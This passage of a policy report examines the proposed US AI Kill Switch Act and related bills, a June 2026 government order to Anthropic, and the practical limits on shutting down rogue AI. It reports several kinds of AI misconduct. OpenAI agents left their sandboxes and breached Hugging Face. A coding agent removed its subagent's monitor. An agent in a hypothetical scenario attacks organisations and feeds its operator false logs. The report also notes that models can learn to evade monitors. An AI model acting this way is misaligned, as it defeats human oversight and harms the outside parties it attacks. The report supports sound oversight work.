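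One recommendation, which applies only to incidents during training, is that the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers simply penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor.

National Law Review expects the guide to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so a developer that ignores it could have to explain why in court. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder argues that the guide leaves victims exposed. The guide does recommend that developers open a channel for reports from affected outsiders and notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. But a victim can use the channel only if it knows which developer to contact. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked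 it when it disclosed the breach, so such a channel at OpenAI would not have helped it that week.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would issue an order, and the AI developer would carry it out. The department would have no direct access to the developer's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

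Lieu's office has posted a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act*, dated 13 July (US House of Representatives, 2026). It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update these definitions annually.

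Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which means any of the following outside structured testing:

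- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

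The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that one of these had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary.

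A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order while it waited. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. A wrongly issued order could therefore keep a model offline for a week before anyone in government had to reconsider it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so it doesn't cover the decision to restart, which is the most important decision to separate under the company's own delegation.

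A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine would strongly deter it. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would make more than $20 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still have money left over. The draft also lets the government go to court, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

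### Gaps in the triggers

The sponsors presented the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the draft might not have covered that breach. The agents were taking a test, and the draft's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandboxes, because the draft defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the draft sets no such limit on "other structured testing". The draft also binds a company only through technology that it offers to others and earns money from, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not sell. The department could change the definitions of covered company and technology when it wrote or updated its rules, but only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

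In other respects the triggers are very broad. Loss of control has no minimum level of harm and can include a system that subverts its own monitoring. The coding agent at OpenAI that removed its subagent's monitor after misreading an instruction might qualify, although nobody was hurt. The proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could order in such a case, but would not remove the power to issue an order.

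The draft also lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred, whereas *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes an authority over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". A model hiding something from its monitor would count as an incident, so the Secretary could then act before anyone was harmed, but tests suggesting that a model was dangerous would not be enough.

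The draft doesn't regulate who inside a company decides to shut a system down. A company could require three signatures before an engineer used the mandated switch and still comply, provided it obeyed the government's order in time. The requirement to act "as soon as practicable" gives a company some reason to prepare, since an order might go unanswered on a Saturday night if nobody had the authority to carry it out.

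### Other bills and the argument over public authority

The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government intervene earlier but would set a higher threshold. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

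| | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After an incident | When catastrophe is imminent |
| Scale of harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million, or no harm at all for some triggers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| What stops | A model's output, access or operation | Development |

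The scale in the last column comes from *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill lists ways such harm could happen, including help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, two departments could give orders about the same model, so a company would need to know which to obey first.

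A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" to shut down AI systems, IT Brew reports. Moran has separately proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed H.R. 9917 as in committee in late August. In September, Semafor described a different bill, from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only viable option before 2027. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

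Supporters argue that companies can't be left to police themselves. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would face criminal charges. It adds that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build the tools to pace AI development. Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that Lieu cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that the industry has an accelerator but no brake.

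The best argument for government shutdown orders is that the people harmed often have no contract with the developer. Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its own systems but could not make OpenAI end the runs. A public authority could act for outsiders, much as the internal delegation gives someone outside the product team the right to stop an agent.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the Secretary as the person who would use it and lists actions, though the company would still have to work out which services depend on the model. The objection is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because the bill might miss the breach that prompted it yet cover a harmless attempt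 to avoid a monitor. Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused, but that doesn't show whether an official should withdraw a particular model that hospitals use.

A power broad enough to cover every dangerous system would be hard to use without also stopping harmless ones. The open-ended order in the draft would be harder to defend than a narrow emergency power with a short time limit, after which the government would have to justify keeping the order in force.

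### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Even without such a law, the American government's order of 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone for up to 19 days. Arab48 reports Lieu as saying that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted the models because of their cybersecurity abilities.

The June restriction responded to what the models could do, whereas H.R. 9917 would allow orders only after one of its listed incidents had occurred. Without such an incident, the bill would not have authorised the restriction, so passing it would not have replaced whatever authority the department used. It would, however, subject orders made under it to published triggers, a proportionality requirement, an appeal and a report to Congress, so people who fear government shutdowns have some reason to want a law like it.

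The case also shows that an order's effect depends on how finely a company can divide its users. The government wanted to exclude some people, but the company could do that only by excluding everyone. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use, but this doesn't help when an order depends on information the company has never asked its users for. Collecting everyone's nationality in case of another such order would create a privacy problem. A provider can at least find out in advance how it can divide access, such as by customer, billing country, product or model, and tell officials before they settle the order's wording.

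### Cutting the power

If a company refuses a shutdown order or can't carry it out, a possible last resort is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that neither federal nor state officials could currently do this both quickly and lawfully. They think a court order is the realistic route if private firms don't act, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop.

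Even with legal authority to order a shutdown, officials would first have to find the machines. This could be difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can happen at many smaller and less visible sites. Cutting grid power might not stop the machines, since data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Cutting network connections instead would mean reaching many private companies, and one missed connection could be enough to keep the agent online.

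Colgan and colleagues use the example of a mid-sized firm to illustrate the problem. The firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, extracts payments and feeds the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware.

H.R. 9917 would do little here. The firm probably earns less than $500 million from the model, so the Secretary couldn't give it an order. An order to the developer wouldn't help, because the developer has no way to turn the model off. The data centre's operator could turn the machines off, but if it was unwilling, getting a court order would take time. The example supports the white paper's main criticism of current proposals, that they concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry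 out the decision.

The white paper is a legal analysis whose conclusions no court has tested. Its scope is also limited to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a national catastrophe, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. If an agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably wouldn't work even if the law were clear.

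### Preparing for an outside order

A company needs someone available at any hour to receive a government order. It can publish one address and telephone number for governments and outsiders reporting an attack, and route all messages and calls to the incident commander and a lawyer on call. Many reports will come from outsiders with no power to order anything, such as a company that has found an agent in its systems. The commander should treat those reports as evidence and check them against the triggers.

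An attacker could pose as a government official, and the company's rota won't list the real official's number. The commander should therefore look up the department's number independently, call back, and ask for a written order that names the system, the action, the legal authority and the official responsible. While she waits, she can still suspend the agent under her own delegation if the delegation's trigger has occurred.

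Legal review shouldn't delay urgent containment. Engineers can carry out a stop that they could reverse the next day while the lawyer examines the verified order and, if it is too broad, prepares an objection. The sequence would be the same under H.R. 9917, because an appeal wouldn't suspend the order. Nobody can fully undo restarting a system, handing over customers' data or deleting something, so orders to do these things should wait for the lawyer unless lives depend on them.

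The lawyer also has to preserve evidence. National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to reconcile its records with their retention schedules and privacy duties, because saving everything a model has read may conflict with a promise to delete it. It also suggests running some investigations under a lawyer's direction to keep them confidential. A company should use that option sparingly, because confidentiality may keep the findings from the engineers who most need them.

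The restart approver needs a written release from whoever gave the order, as well as the usual evidence that the system is safe. Because an order may have no end date, the company should ask on the first day what the government would accept as proof of a repair.

Customers need a plan too. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns in its slides that companies often improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker, because nobody has worked out which business functions depend on each component. It recommends deciding beforehand how much each option would harm the business and who has the authority to accept that harm. A provider can use the same list of dependencies to see which customers an order would affect and send them a prepared notice. The company that rents the model should assume that the notice may arrive after the model is unavailable, and test whether its refund and customer-records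 work can continue for 19 days with another model or human staff.
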